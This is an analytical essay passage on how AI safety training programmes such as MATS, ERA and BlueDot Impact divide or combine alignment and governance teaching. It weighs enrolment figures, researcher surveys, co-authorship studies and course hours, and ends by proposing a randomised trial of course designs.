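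Evaluations policy has a less secure place. Designing evaluations is now a major part of technical fellowships. In summer 2026, 11 of the 34 streams open to Empirical applicants in MATS's analysis were about tests for dangerous capabilities. Mentors in those streams put the most weight on machine-learning engineering, though their preferences were harder to predict than those of interpretability mentors. Evaluations policy, which covers the rules for using such tests, is a much smaller subject. Its clearest placement is MATS's auditing and evaluation standards stream, while ERA divides it between streams. A fellow in any of these streams would have to find the other kinds of expertise elsewhere.

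Preparation for these placements hasn't improved as much. ML4Good still runs separate technical and governance bootcamps. MATS (2026) described its ideal applicant for summer 2026 as having knowledge equivalent to BlueDot Impact's technical or governance course, and experience in technical research or policy work. Its 2023–24 description mentioned only the alignment course, but an applicant could still meet the newer one with one kind of training.

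MIRI found that promising technical governance researchers had usually spent significant time learning about the subject before joining a fellowship. Its reading lists are for the first couple of dozen hours after an introductory course, so people have to do much of the preparation on their own. This favours those with free time and the confidence to study a subject that no course has taught them. MIRI's resources help, but it developed them for one cohort and may not keep them up to date.

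### A separate stream, or part of another?

The best argument for a separate technical governance stream is that applicants can easily see it. In summer 2026, 139 people chose Technical Governance at MATS but not Policy and Strategy. Some of them were presumably engineers who didn't think of themselves as policy researchers and might not have applied to a track called Policy and Governance. MATS's current description of that track mentions technical systems, but an engineer has to read past the title to find this. Without the number of engineers who applied in autumn, we can't tell how many the merger put off.

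A separate stream can also protect places for technical governance. If ERA put all its governance fellows in one group, technical projects would have to compete with proposals on regulation or diplomacy, which more people are qualified to write. Aiming for 8 to 12 fellows in each stream sets a minimum size for the subject and gives fellows colleagues who can comment on their work.

Labels also affect funding for computing. For the January 2027 cohort, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical streams and up to $8,000 in non-technical ones. A fellow who tests whether a cloud provider can recognise a disguised training run might need as much computing as one who studies a model's behaviour. It's unclear whether a technical project inside the governance track would qualify for the larger amount, because MATS refers to "tracks" in one part of its announcement and "streams"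 in another.

There are also good arguments for merging the tracks. Most Technical Governance applicants at MATS had already applied to both governance tracks, where they faced the same kind of rubric and mentors ranked them at about the same rate. Little besides its name distinguished the separate track. When MATS merged the two, mentors for verification and auditing kept their streams, so the loss was probably smaller than the disappearance of a track suggests.

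A separate technical governance stream also creates new divisions. At ERA, someone interested in evaluations policy now has three streams to choose from instead of two, and none of them covers the whole subject. Small programmes would struggle to find enough specialist mentors for a third stream. A stream made up only of technical governance specialists could also become isolated, like the streams it was meant to connect, especially if its fellows seldom worked with lawyers or with people who train models.

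Moving technical governance into the technical side would be worse for most of the field's subjects. Under its Empirical formula, MATS would have rejected many hardware engineers, cryptographers and auditors because they lacked machine-learning experience. Evaluations are the exception, since developers and regulators can often use the same tests.

A separate stream for compute governance seems easier to justify when a programme admits people by subject, as ERA does, and when all applicants take the same broad test. Programmes where mentors choose their own fellows, such as Pivotal and MATS, can do without one, but they would still need to let engineers show what they can build and to set computing budgets by project.

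Neither arrangement solves the problem of evaluations policy. Cross-listing would be more useful, and MATS already does it for verification and security. A stream on auditing and evaluation standards, listed under both the Empirical and the Policy and Governance tracks, could recruit people who run tests and people who write rules to work on the same project.

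## Did the split create two communities with different views of the problem?

If the split created two communities, graduates of the alignment and governance tracks should take different kinds of jobs, disagree about which risks and remedies matter, cite different people, and write papers with different collaborators. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows graduates of both tracks and compares them on these points. The evidence consists of a follow-up of one alignment course, some surveys of people already working in the field, and a few studies of co-authorship.

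### Jobs after the course

The most detailed outcome figures are for the 2022 alignment course. BlueDot Impact estimated from application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles that 18 of the 342 people offered a place already worked on AI safety. Two years later it sent out a survey, searched their LinkedIn pages, personal websites and blogs, and counted 123 working on AI safety about full-time. It reports this as a rise from 5% to 37%, although 123 is 36% of 342.

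| People offered a place in 2022 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already worked on AI safety | 18 | 5% |
| Planned to, and did two years later | 85 | 25% |
| Had other plans or none, but did two years later | 20 | 6% |
| Did not work on it two years later | 219 | 64% |

These numbers assume the first 18 were still in the field. For the 85 who already planned such a career, BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find good roles sooner and perform better in them. It believes most of the other 20 would not be in the field without the course, based on a comparison of their plans in 2022 with what they later did and their survey answers. So by BlueDot's account, the course brought at most about 6% of its participants into the field, far less than the headline rise suggests.

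That 6% is also uncertain because BlueDot had no comparison group. It had turned down 108 of its 450 applicants, and following them up would have given a rough idea of how many people entered the field without the course. The comparison would have been imperfect, since BlueDot presumably rejected the weaker applicants. Some of the 20 might also have changed their plans without the course, because ChatGPT came out ten months after it began.

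BlueDot used a single category, AI safety, which is the bigger problem for the question of two communities. A graduate who trains models at a company and one who drafts export rules at a think tank would both count, so the figures can't show whether the alignment course led to alignment jobs.

BlueDot doesn't seem to have published a similar follow-up of its governance graduates. According to the current page for its technical course, hundreds of the more than 10,000 people BlueDot has trained now work in the field, but that figure covers all its courses. In a review of the June 2024 alignment round, Jones measured projects instead of careers. Half the participants completed a project, up from 36% in March, and reviewers rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, up from 42%. The information for a governance study may exist, since BlueDot offered in *AI Governance Course* to introduce participants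 to recruiters.

A difference in jobs would be weak evidence in any case, because the two courses recruited different people.

### Views of the risks and remedies

Two surveys separate technical specialists from governance specialists, and both are very small.

In May 2021, before EA Cambridge had a governance track, a MIRI researcher sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because humanity had done too little technical safety research. Among respondents at the main research organisations, 10 of the 15 technical researchers put the chance above 10%, compared with one of the four who worked only on strategy or governance. This is consistent with technical researchers seeing AI risk as more of a technical problem, but four people is too few to draw a conclusion from. If the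 gap was real, it existed before the courses split.

The respondents' employers seem to have mattered at least as much. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI systems would drastically worsen the future by failing to do what the people deploying them intended. The average was 80% at MIRI and about 21% at OpenAI, although the researcher had chosen both organisations for their technical safety work.

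In the other comparison, from 2023, Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism reported on a survey that asked experts which kinds of people the field should try harder to reach. Of the 54 experts who were sent the survey, 19 answered. Eleven of them did technical work and eleven did governance work, including three who did both.

| Priority | Governance specialists | Technical specialists |
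|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information security experts | Information security experts and promising machine-learning PhD students (tied) |
| 2 | Current policymakers | – |
| 3 | Promising machine-learning PhD students and graduate policy students (tied) | Current policymakers and academics in machine learning or computer science (tied) |

Technical and governance specialists wanted very similar kinds of people to join the field. Technical specialists wanted more policymakers, governance specialists wanted more machine-learning students, and each group also wanted more people like itself. They differed more about the effective altruism movement. Governance specialists agreed much more strongly that AI safety should include many more people who weren't interested in the movement.

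Justen and colleagues warned that the differences might not mean much because there were so few respondents. The experts were well known to experienced staff at the researchers' charity, and all of them worried about catastrophic risks from AI, so the list was unlikely to include people who saw the problem very differently. Respondents worked at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and GovAI, so probably few had learned the subject on a cohort course. The published comparison covers recruitment and effective altruism, but not which dangers each group considered most serious.

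A larger survey did cover dangers, but its published results don't separate the two groups. In August 2020, five months before the pilot course began, 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations answered the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They were asked to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, and to estimate the likelihood of six causes: three involving AI systems with the wrong goals, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

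The median estimates for the five named causes were all between 10% and 12.5%, but individuals disagreed widely. For every cause, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one cause a probability of 10% or less.

This disagreement doesn't look like a division into camps. If the researchers had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different cause, their answers would have differed from the average by about 28 percentage points. The actual difference was 9 to 18 points, depending on the cause. The organisers also found only weak correlations between respondents' ratings of different causes. If technical researchers had all feared misaligned AI and governance researchers had all feared war and misuse, the correlations would probably have been stronger. However, respondents skipped any cause they had thought about for less than an hour,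 which may have hidden a pattern.

More recent evidence also doesn't fit a division of views by track. In February 2026, 58 leaders of work on existential risk each chose up to three sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy ranked near the top, as did policy and governance. Technical safety research ranked tenth out of 14, and only 15% chose it. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. One reader of the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas.

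Technical researchers also say they value governance. The 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about interpretability, evaluations that test a model from the outside, and governance research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which concerns scientific research, states that technical solutions alone "will be far from sufficient" without robust policies. But agreeing that both kinds of work matter is easy, so asking technical and governance researchers how they would divide the same budget would be more informative.

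Other surveys do not compare technical and governance people. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed 92 experts at companies building AGI, in academia and in civil society on 50 statements about what those companies should do, and 51 replied. GovAI's *New Survey* summarises the results as broad consensus on many of the practices. The researchers recruited people by where they worked, so a lawyer and a machine-learning engineer at the same company would have been in the same group. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares alignment researchers with effective altruists. A survey in late 2022 collected 107 answers from people who knew about AI governance, but had no technical group.

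*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two distinct viewpoints, which were associated with how familiar people were with the main ideas of AI safety. Many experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to those ideas. This suggests that reading about AI safety shapes opinions, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Either way, both tracks taught the basics of AI safety, so the survey doesn't show a divide between them.

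### Who writes with whom

Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment and governance researchers write papers together or cite each other. The closest large study instead examines the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that focuses on present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems.

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant. A paper counted as safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, as ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and as mixed otherwise. Roytburg and Miller classified authors the same way, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

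The researchers found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. To see how much of this separation could be chance, they shuffled the field labels among the authors many times and measured the network again.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of safety and ethics authors connected by five or fewer steps of co-authorship | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
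| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

On these measures, the separation is only moderately greater than chance. About half of the authors (51%) had papers that matched keywords from both lists, so many researchers at least used the vocabulary of both fields.

These results provide little evidence about the split between alignment and governance. Governance researchers often publish reports or write for law and policy journals, which the study left out. Roytburg and Miller also drew on literature about regulation when they compiled the ethics keywords, so they may have counted some governance papers as ethics. Another study of the divide between ethics and safety, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), covers 3,555 papers and suggests that governance is a shared concern. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice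 and existing harms, and safety papers with risks from future capabilities, but both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

Institutions working on AI safety seem well connected. *What holds AI safety together?* maps the institutions behind 200 papers and finds that 95.6% of them belong to a single connected network. It also finds that institutions had only a slight preference for partners of their own type, at 0.087 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means that they work only with their own type. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were more insular than universities and nonprofits. But technical and governance authors could still have been writing separately, because a single university may employ both.

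The most direct evidence for separate groups of authors is *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, from 2022. It used software to sort articles into five clusters by similarity, one of which was governance. The most prolific authors differed strongly from cluster to cluster, but this was also true among the alignment clusters, such as research on systems that act in an environment and on the theoretical foundations of alignment. The first full governance course had only just ended, so its graduates can't have caused much of the pattern.

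Some papers cite work from the other field. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote, has a paragraph on governance that cites Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and earlier work on races between AI developers. It directs readers to the governance syllabus and suggests that developers would find it easier to cooperate if they could certify facts about how they had trained their models, which is a technical governance problem. But Ngo worked in both areas, so the paper can't show what alignment researchers usually cite. Checking the reference lists of papers in the 2022 clusters would be a fairly easy way to find out.

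### Sorting before training

Any differences between the two sets of graduates may have existed before the courses. BlueDot asked for future technical researchers for one course and policymakers for the other, and the organisers had been matching participants by expertise since 2021. Most people who took the courses had already read a book or some blog posts about AI safety, according to one of BlueDot's founders, so they probably arrived with opinions.

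Fellowship applicants show a similar pattern. Among 719 people who applied to two MATS rounds in 2024 and gave their gender, interest in interpretability skewed most male and interest in governance skewed most female. The likely reason is what applicants had studied or worked on before, in fields they had chosen years before they read any AI safety syllabus. Men are about 80% of physicists and software engineers, while women are about 60% of people in the humanities.

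The research had also divided before 2021. Dafoe's agenda dates from 2018, and the alignment paper Ngo co-wrote cites work on AI races from 2016. The August 2020 survey went to organisations that specialised in policy as well as to technical groups. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counted and classified publications in the field, found a "severe lack" of research into concrete policies, and named value alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) as the most important long-term topic. The course organisers built their syllabi from existing readings, so they were likely to reproduce whatever division those readings had.

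There are still good reasons to expect that the courses had some effect. The founder who described the students' earlier reading also argued that a course presents a field's problems as its designer sees them and helps others adopt that picture more quickly. On this view, a field grows when many people think about a problem within the same framework. The founder also valued the networks that courses create. For example, a PhD student whose professor knows nothing about AI safety can work with someone from the course. If the founder is right, two courses that each spend only about an eighth of their reading time on the other's subject should produce two pictures of the problem and two networks.

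The founder also conceded that nobody can know what participants would have done without the course, because they were already interested in the subject when they took it. BlueDot could still learn more by comparing engineers, whom both courses admitted, across the two. However, engineers who choose a governance course may already think differently from other engineers.

For now, selection is the better-supported explanation of any difference between the graduates. Direct evidence shows that the programs recruited different people and that the two kinds of research were already separate, but no one has measured whether either course changed its students' beliefs.

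### Moves from alignment to governance

Some people and organisations have moved between the two subjects. Ngo is the clearest example. When the alignment course ran in early 2023 on a syllabus Ngo had designed, BlueDot Impact introduced Ngo as a member of OpenAI's governance team.

MIRI made a similar move as an organisation. In 2021 it was still one of the first places to look for technical safety researchers. It later turned towards governance, and many of the projects it suggested for its 2026 fellowship concerned an international halt to AI development. An organisation that wants such a halt presumably doubts that alignment research will be ready in time, so MIRI's view of the alignment problem may have led it to governance. That is the opposite of what we would expect if a technical view of the problem kept people out of policy.

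Three of the 19 experts surveyed by Justen and colleagues worked on both alignment and governance. The sample is small, but it suggests that combining the two was not unusual among established people in 2023.

Ngo and MIRI both moved from technical work towards governance. Examples in the opposite direction are harder to find, perhaps because technical fellowships test for coding and machine learning, while a policy team may hire an engineer who writes well. Ngo and MIRI also had reputations in the field before they moved, and a recent graduate may find the move harder. BlueDot could check this by sorting the 123 people in its follow-up by type of work and counting the alignment graduates who now work on governance.

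A few people who work across fields can account for many of the links between them. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations that stayed within a single field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. If the links between alignment and governance are similar, they may depend on a small number of people, and a few career changes could weaken them.

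### The case for specialising

BlueDot's founder argued that the courses had advanced both fields by bringing policymakers up to date on governance and giving thousands of technical people a way into alignment. Leading alignment organisations regularly told the team that the courses had raised the level of conversation at job interviews. The founder acknowledged that there were few concrete measures of this, and an organisation's own impressions of its success are weak evidence. But the claim is plausible, and if it is true, two separate courses did more good than a single course that suited neither group would have.

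The same essay gives reasons for keeping audiences apart. The founder concluded from the troubles of the old Cambridge discussion group that "a space for everyone is a space for no-one". Time is also limited, since learning machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time study. A short course can introduce a software engineer to alignment or a civil servant to AI regulation, but it can't teach either of them the other's profession.

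Different views needn't be a problem, because a field in which everyone agreed about the main danger would do badly if they were all wrong. In the 2020 survey, respondents gave a median of 20% to causes other than the five named ones, and most of those they described had no public write-up. People with different training may be more likely to notice such dangers, as long as they hear about each other's findings.

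Specialisation may not meet that condition. In a public exchange about MATS in late 2025, someone who helps run the program said that the average fellow spent much more time on experiments, and less on reading about AI safety strategy, than three years earlier. The speaker approved of this change because most mentors mainly wanted people who could carry out research and thought that judgement about what to work on could come later. A critic who hires for another organisation replied that many mentors who do good research don't know what matters most for the field as a whole, and worried that the program was producing capable staff for existing teams when the field also needed people who could lead new ones.

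The two were discussing strategy in general, but their point also applies to governance. An engineer who designs evaluations doesn't need to know how a bill becomes law, but should know that a regulator might one day block a model because of an evaluation's result.

MATS had tried to provide this wider view through strategy workshops and reading groups, but fellows were much less interested in these than in its seminars. One reader suspected that fellows had little time for strategy because they were competing for funding to extend their projects. The MATS speaker partly agreed, but pointed out that 75% of the previous cohort had received an extension.

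## Should alignment and governance be taught together?

MATS offered strategy to its fellows as an optional extra, and most had more urgent things to do. An introductory course can instead cover the wider strategic picture in the sessions everyone attends. Organisers have done this with a shared first course that leads to specialised ones, or with a single syllabus covering both alignment and governance, though BlueDot Impact's 2023 courses did neither.

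### A shared start, then branches

BlueDot Impact redesigned its courses in 2025. OpenAI had announced its o3 model in December 2024, and the model's results in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot decided that its courses weren't comprehensive enough and interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety about what the field needed. The interviewees favoured conflicting strategies. Those who worried most about malicious users leaned towards central government control of AI training and deployment, while those who worried most about concentrated power leaned towards decentralised training and a society that could absorb attacks.

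BlueDot settled on defence in depth, an approach engineers use for nuclear reactors and aircraft. It relies on several independent safeguards, so that when one fails another may hold. This meant BlueDot did not have to pick one strategy. It sorted most AI safety work into five layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples of work | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop reckless or hostile groups from building the most dangerous systems | Compute governance, regulation, treaties | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts, policy designers |
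| Detect | Find out what a system can do before it does harm | Evaluations, interpretability, audits | Interpretability researchers, evaluators, compliance auditors |
| Constrain | Keep control of a system that has dangerous abilities | Alignment, control, defences against misuse | Alignment researchers, control engineers, people who attack systems to find weaknesses |
| Withstand | Help society survive attacks that use AI | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response | Biosecurity experts, cybersecurity specialists, crisis responders |
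| Adapt | Manage wider economic and social change | Economic reform, new forms of governance | Economists, governance researchers, philosophers |

The five layers cut across the old division between alignment and governance. BlueDot judged that all of them need governance, and that at least "detect" and "constrain" need technical safety work. Chip security is in the same layer as treaties, and company auditing is in the same layer as interpretability research.

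But BlueDot still planned four parallel courses: AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Defensive Engineering for people who build resilient infrastructure, and Technical AI Safety for machine-learning engineers. It didn't explain why it rejected one course per layer, but the descriptions suggest that it grouped students by profession rather than by the work each layer requires. A course on prevention would have had to suit both a treaty negotiator and a chip designer, and the first organisers had split their course because of the same difficulty with mixed groups. The drawback is that BlueDot planned to teach many specialists separately after identifying how they depend on each other.

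In BlueDot Impact's 2025 plan, the only course below these four was a two-hour introduction called *Future of AI*, and AGI Strategy was one of the parallel tracks. AGI Strategy has since become the usual first course. BlueDot recommends it to people heading for technical or governance jobs who want the strategic picture first, and to those unsure which direction to take. Defensive Engineering seems not to have opened. *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026) lists the four courses then running as strategy, technical safety, governance and biosecurity.

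The shared course didn't keep the five layers either. In April 2026, AGI Strategy had a unit on defence in depth that covered three of them, with 30 minutes of material on prevention, 50 on constraint and 30 on resilience. BlueDot Impact's *Defence in Depth* listed the core readings on prevention as an open letter calling for an international treaty and a chapter about a government-run AI project. An introduction to compute governance was optional. By September, BlueDot Impact had replaced the unit with "Strategies for the AGI Transition", which includes sessions on the technical challenge, the pace of development and objections.

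### What the courses cost in hours

In late 2026, the AGI Strategy course took 25 hours, Technical AI Safety took 30 and Frontier AI Governance took 40, so a student would need 95 hours to take all three.

| Route | Hours | Weeks, part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, then technical safety | 55 | 11 |
| Strategy, then governance | 65 | 11 |
| Technical safety and governance, without strategy | 70 | 12 |
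| All three | 95 | 17 |

The shared course takes up 45% of the hours on the first route and 38% on the second, compared with four of seven weeks in the summer of 2021.

The shared course, AGI Strategy, is also becoming easier to skip. Earlier in 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you?* (2026) described it as "a prerequisite and not … a ticket", since BlueDot still rejected some of the course's graduates. In July, BlueDot listed the governance course at 25 hours and only recommended taking AGI Strategy first. By November, BlueDot had lengthened the governance course to 40 hours and required no earlier BlueDot course, although it said some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks would help. It still strongly recommended taking AGI Strategy before the technical course.

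A governance student who followed the recommended order in July would have spent 50 hours on the two courses. By November, the same student could go straight to governance and finish in 40 hours, without having taken a class with future alignment researchers. BlueDot Impact doesn't seem to have explained the change, but the longer governance course may teach more of the background itself. According to BlueDot's outline, its opening unit covers the purpose of evaluations, the work of METR and Epoch AI, and system cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's abilities and risks.

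Policy students who skip the strategy course therefore still learn to read some technical evidence, but engineers who skip it get no governance unit. The strong recommendation matters more for engineers, and it is the one BlueDot kept.

Local groups can make the order of the courses even less strict. Landes says anyone may reuse BlueDot's curricula without asking, as long as they credit BlueDot and give the course a distinct name. AI Safety Montréal is running its strategy course on Mondays from 23 November to 21 December 2026, and its *Frontier AI Governance course* on Tuesdays from 17 November to 22 December. A resident could attend both, but couldn't finish one before starting the other.

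### Finding five hours for governance

Governance could be taught within the technical course instead of in a shared one. The Technical AI Safety course has six units of about five hours each, including discussion, and a governance unit of that length would replace one of the four central units. The times below come from BlueDot Impact and cover only preparation.

| Unit | Minutes | What students would lose |
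|---|---|---|
| Training safer models | 205 | Choosing training data, and teaching a model right from wrong |
| Detecting danger | 160 | Evaluations, and how one AI company tests its models |
| Understanding AI | 155 | Interpretability, including two hours on how researchers use it |
| Minimising harm | 160 | Safeguards that assume a model will cause harm, and ways to interrupt an attack |

Cutting "Detecting danger" would undermine a governance unit, which would rely on evaluations for much of its material. Shortening all four units equally would remove about 45 minutes of preparation and half an hour of discussion from each. Students would keep an outline of every subject but lose about a quarter of the detail. BlueDot could instead lengthen the course to 35 hours, but when it added a week to the alignment course in 2024, attendance at the last teaching session fell slightly.

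Five hours wouldn't cover much governance, either. BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, a three-hour set of readings in the third unit of the governance course, has students compare nine long-term strategies by whether governments or companies control AI and whether that control is centralised or distributed. The report they use rates each strategy's feasibility and its risks of AI takeover, war and concentrated power. Students then examine five American proposals for their assumptions, such as who would do the overseeing. This one exercise would use up all the preparation time in an engineer's single governance unit.

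A narrower unit that followed one evaluation from its design to a regulator's decision might be worth the hours. It would use what students had already learned in "Detecting danger", but it would still leave out most of what governance students learn about governments and treaties.

### One syllabus for everyone

MIT AI Alignment teaches alignment and governance in one syllabus of eight weekly meetings, which follow a self-paced introduction to machine learning. Students do no work between meetings. The meetings cover trends in AI, two kinds of alignment failure, threats, control and oversight, interpretability and evaluations, governance and liability, and careers.

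The combined syllabus gives governance one week in eight, about the same share as BlueDot's alignment course did in 2023. That week covers tort law (which lets people sue over harm), compute governance, American export controls on China, and the tools available to regulators. If the meetings last two hours, as the introductory meetings at Harvard and MIT did in 2022, BlueDot's governance students now spend about twenty times as long on the subject as students on the combined syllabus. But unlike the 2023 course, the combined syllabus guarantees that every student who attends studies some governance.

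Google DeepMind's course of recorded talks and exercises is much shorter, at about 75 minutes, but it gives governance a larger share of the time, with three talks that total 18 minutes. Judging by their titles, these talks cover what institutions such as AI companies can do to make development safer, including testing for dangerous capabilities. None seems to be about legislation. The course is useful for someone with a free hour, but a viewer could easily conclude that governance is mainly self-regulation by developers.

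Universities have more time, but a combined course there can still suit only one kind of student. Harvard's graduate course on AI safety (Barak 2025, *CS 2881R*) covers both technical questions and effects on society, but it requires proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, which rules out most people with a law or politics degree. Barez's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day course at Oxford, included the social side of alignment as one of its four topics, and its guest lecturers included Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. At Stanford, Reich, a political theorist who spent 2024–25 advising the US AI Safety Institute, and Persily, a law professor, approach the subject from politics and law.

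Instructors can also add a small amount of policy to an existing technical course. *Educating a Responsible AI Workforce* (2025) describes a two-lecture module on AI policy, with an in-class activity, piloted in a graduate introduction to machine learning in 2024. Its designers argued that the usual computer science curriculum leaves students badly prepared for AI law and policy. Two lectures take little time from other material in a semester, and they reach students who would never apply for a governance course. The module covered AI policy in general, so its format is more useful than its content as a model for an AI safety course.

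### Two courses with no common start

BlueDot's separate courses shared a few introductory readings, and the first session of both included a video on how ChatGPT works, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Foundational concepts to understand AI* (2023). But students on the two courses didn't discuss this material together.

By early 2025 BlueDot also had a general introduction, *Intro to Transformative AI*. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* directed people there if they lacked the background for governance, whereas the shared strategy course is meant for well-prepared applicants too. The full *AI Governance Course* took about 60 hours at the time, including its project, and a student could finish it without discussing the subject with anyone from the alignment course.

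### Reasons to keep them apart

The most practical reason for teaching them separately is that technical work has prerequisites. AI Safety Montréal asks applicants to its *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* course for a code sample and knowledge of Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability. The course runs from nine to five on 14 Saturdays, a total of 112 hours including lunch. A civil servant has no reason to do this before learning about AI regulation.

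A survey course on AI safety requires far less preparation than training for technical research. BlueDot Impact says its two-hour course on the foundations of AI is enough preparation for its Technical AI Safety course. Prerequisites are therefore a good reason to offer practical training separately, but a weak reason to keep policy students out of a survey course.

The need for machine learning may be even smaller in governance. In *Jamie B's quick takes*, Jamie B, a machine-learning engineer who was moving into governance, argued from experience that people there don't really need a technical background. Jamie B thought it more useful to know how companies train, test and release models, how their engineers think and where those engineers get their news, none of which an online machine-learning course teaches. Jamie B acknowledged not justifying many of these claims. If they are right,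 they support separate technical training, but they also support bringing policy people together with engineers, who could explain these things.

A better argument for separate tracks is that they leave more time for depth. Course hours are limited, and subjects that lose time to shared material tend to be dropped. A commenter on *How educational courses help build fields* considered starting a course on conceptual alignment, partly because BlueDot had removed agent foundations from its alignment course. The proposed course was for people who already knew the basics, and would have included a second weekly session for them to test their ideas on each other. A merged course would put several subjects at risk of being cut at once. This is a reason to keep the advanced parts separate, but students could still take 25 shared hours first if they are willing to spend the extra five weeks.

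The first organisers' argument for grouping people with similar backgrounds still holds for technical discussions, but BlueDot now mixes backgrounds in two of its three main AI safety courses. Recent cohorts of the strategy course have included teachers, lawyers, engineers and community organisers, and the governance course invites engineers and founders as well as diplomats and journalists.

Those groups had also passed a demanding selection process. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* (2026) says that BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants and wants people who are already taking action. For the governance course, BlueDot rejected about three-quarters of applicants. Mixed groups of six to nine motivated people may work well when the readings assume no mathematics, but they probably would not if the group were working through the details of interpretability.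 A university society that accepts everyone might also find mixed groups harder to run than BlueDot does.

### Reasons to teach them together

People from the two tracks need to understand each other's terms. *Introducing SyDFAIS* (2025), a proposal for coordinating the AI safety field with BlueDot as its case study, listed the lack of agreed definitions and the fragmentation between technical and governance approaches among the field's main problems. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the researcher David Krueger argued that technical people should do much more work in support of governance. Krueger also said that nobody in the AI safety community really understood the neighbouring AI ethics community, even though the latter had relevant expertise.

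Students can learn a shared vocabulary in separate courses, however. The 2023 courses taught some of it through similar opening readings, and the current governance course teaches students what an evaluation is for. But separate readings can't easily give students practice in explaining things to each other. An engineer finds out that "the model failed the test" is ambiguous when a lawyer in the same discussion asks what the company would then have to do.

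Joint teaching may also help people choose a career. Someone who has studied only one subject can't compare it with the other, and separate courses make people choose before they start. In *Finding Your Leverage Point*, the last unit of BlueDot Impact's governance course, students spend about an hour listing what they believe, what needs doing and what they could contribute, including legal knowledge, coding and experience of evaluating models. They also name the one thing they would work on for the next six months. These are good questions, but students reach them after about 35 hours on governance. By then, an engineer might answer differently than they would have after a strategy course.

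However, many applicants have already made up their minds, as had most of the 2022 alignment graduates who later worked in the field. For them, the shared course is a five-week delay. BlueDot tells undecided people on its course page that the purpose of the course is to find a direction, but says in its admissions post that it wants applicants with a specific reason to take the course now and a plan more specific than applying for fellowships. The people whose choices the course could change most may therefore write the weakest applications.

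The last argument for combined courses is that compute governance and evaluations policy need both kinds of knowledge. This is true, but none of the combined courses covers these subjects in enough depth. In April 2026, a student could finish AGI Strategy without reading the optional introduction to compute governance. MIT's students cover the subject in one meeting that also covers tort law and export controls. Students can learn from these courses that the problems exist, but someone who wants to work on them will still need a specialised placement.

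Courses could also bring students together again after they have specialised. An engineer from the technical course and a lawyer from the governance course could spend a few weeks designing an inspection rule and the test it relies on. BlueDot already runs a 30-hour project course for technical graduates, with weekly mentoring, but it requires coding experience. A joint version would take no hours from either syllabus, but it would need mentors who could judge both the technical and the governance work, and such mentors are scarce.

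### How to compare the designs fairly

Comparing graduates of existing courses would mostly reflect who was admitted, since admission rates and requirements differ. A fairer test would randomly assign admitted applicants who were willing to take any version. One group could take strategy and then technical safety, another could study both subjects from one syllabus, and a third could take the technical course followed by more technical work. All three would need the same 55 hours, so that a combined course couldn't look better only because it was longer. People heading for governance would need a matching trial.

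The organisers should measure knowledge of both subjects before and after, to see what each group gave up. To find out whether the courses change people's problem maps, they could ask students to divide 100 points among the five layers according to where more work would help most. Students could also write a short recommendation based on a real evaluation report and a draft law. A lawyer and an engineer would mark the recommendations without knowing which course each student had taken. A year later, the organisers could ask students whether they had worked with someone from the other background, and after two years they could sort everyone's jobs by type. They would have to include people who dropped out, or a course that drove away its weaker students would seem better than it was.

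The number of students limits what such a trial could show. It would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference in test scores (half of the usual spread between students). If 2% of one group and 4% of the other went into technical governance, it would need about 1,140 people per group to have the same chance of detecting that difference. BlueDot has taught about 12,000 people in all. A trial could therefore settle within a few months whether joint teaching improves understanding, but measuring its effect on careers would take years and several organisations.

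In 2026, BlueDot stopped requiring governance students to take AGI Strategy first, but it also lengthened the governance course from 25 to 40 hours, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the two changes. Comparing students within the current course would avoid this, since some will have taken AGI Strategy and others won't. BlueDot could use their applications to check how their views and experience differed beforehand.

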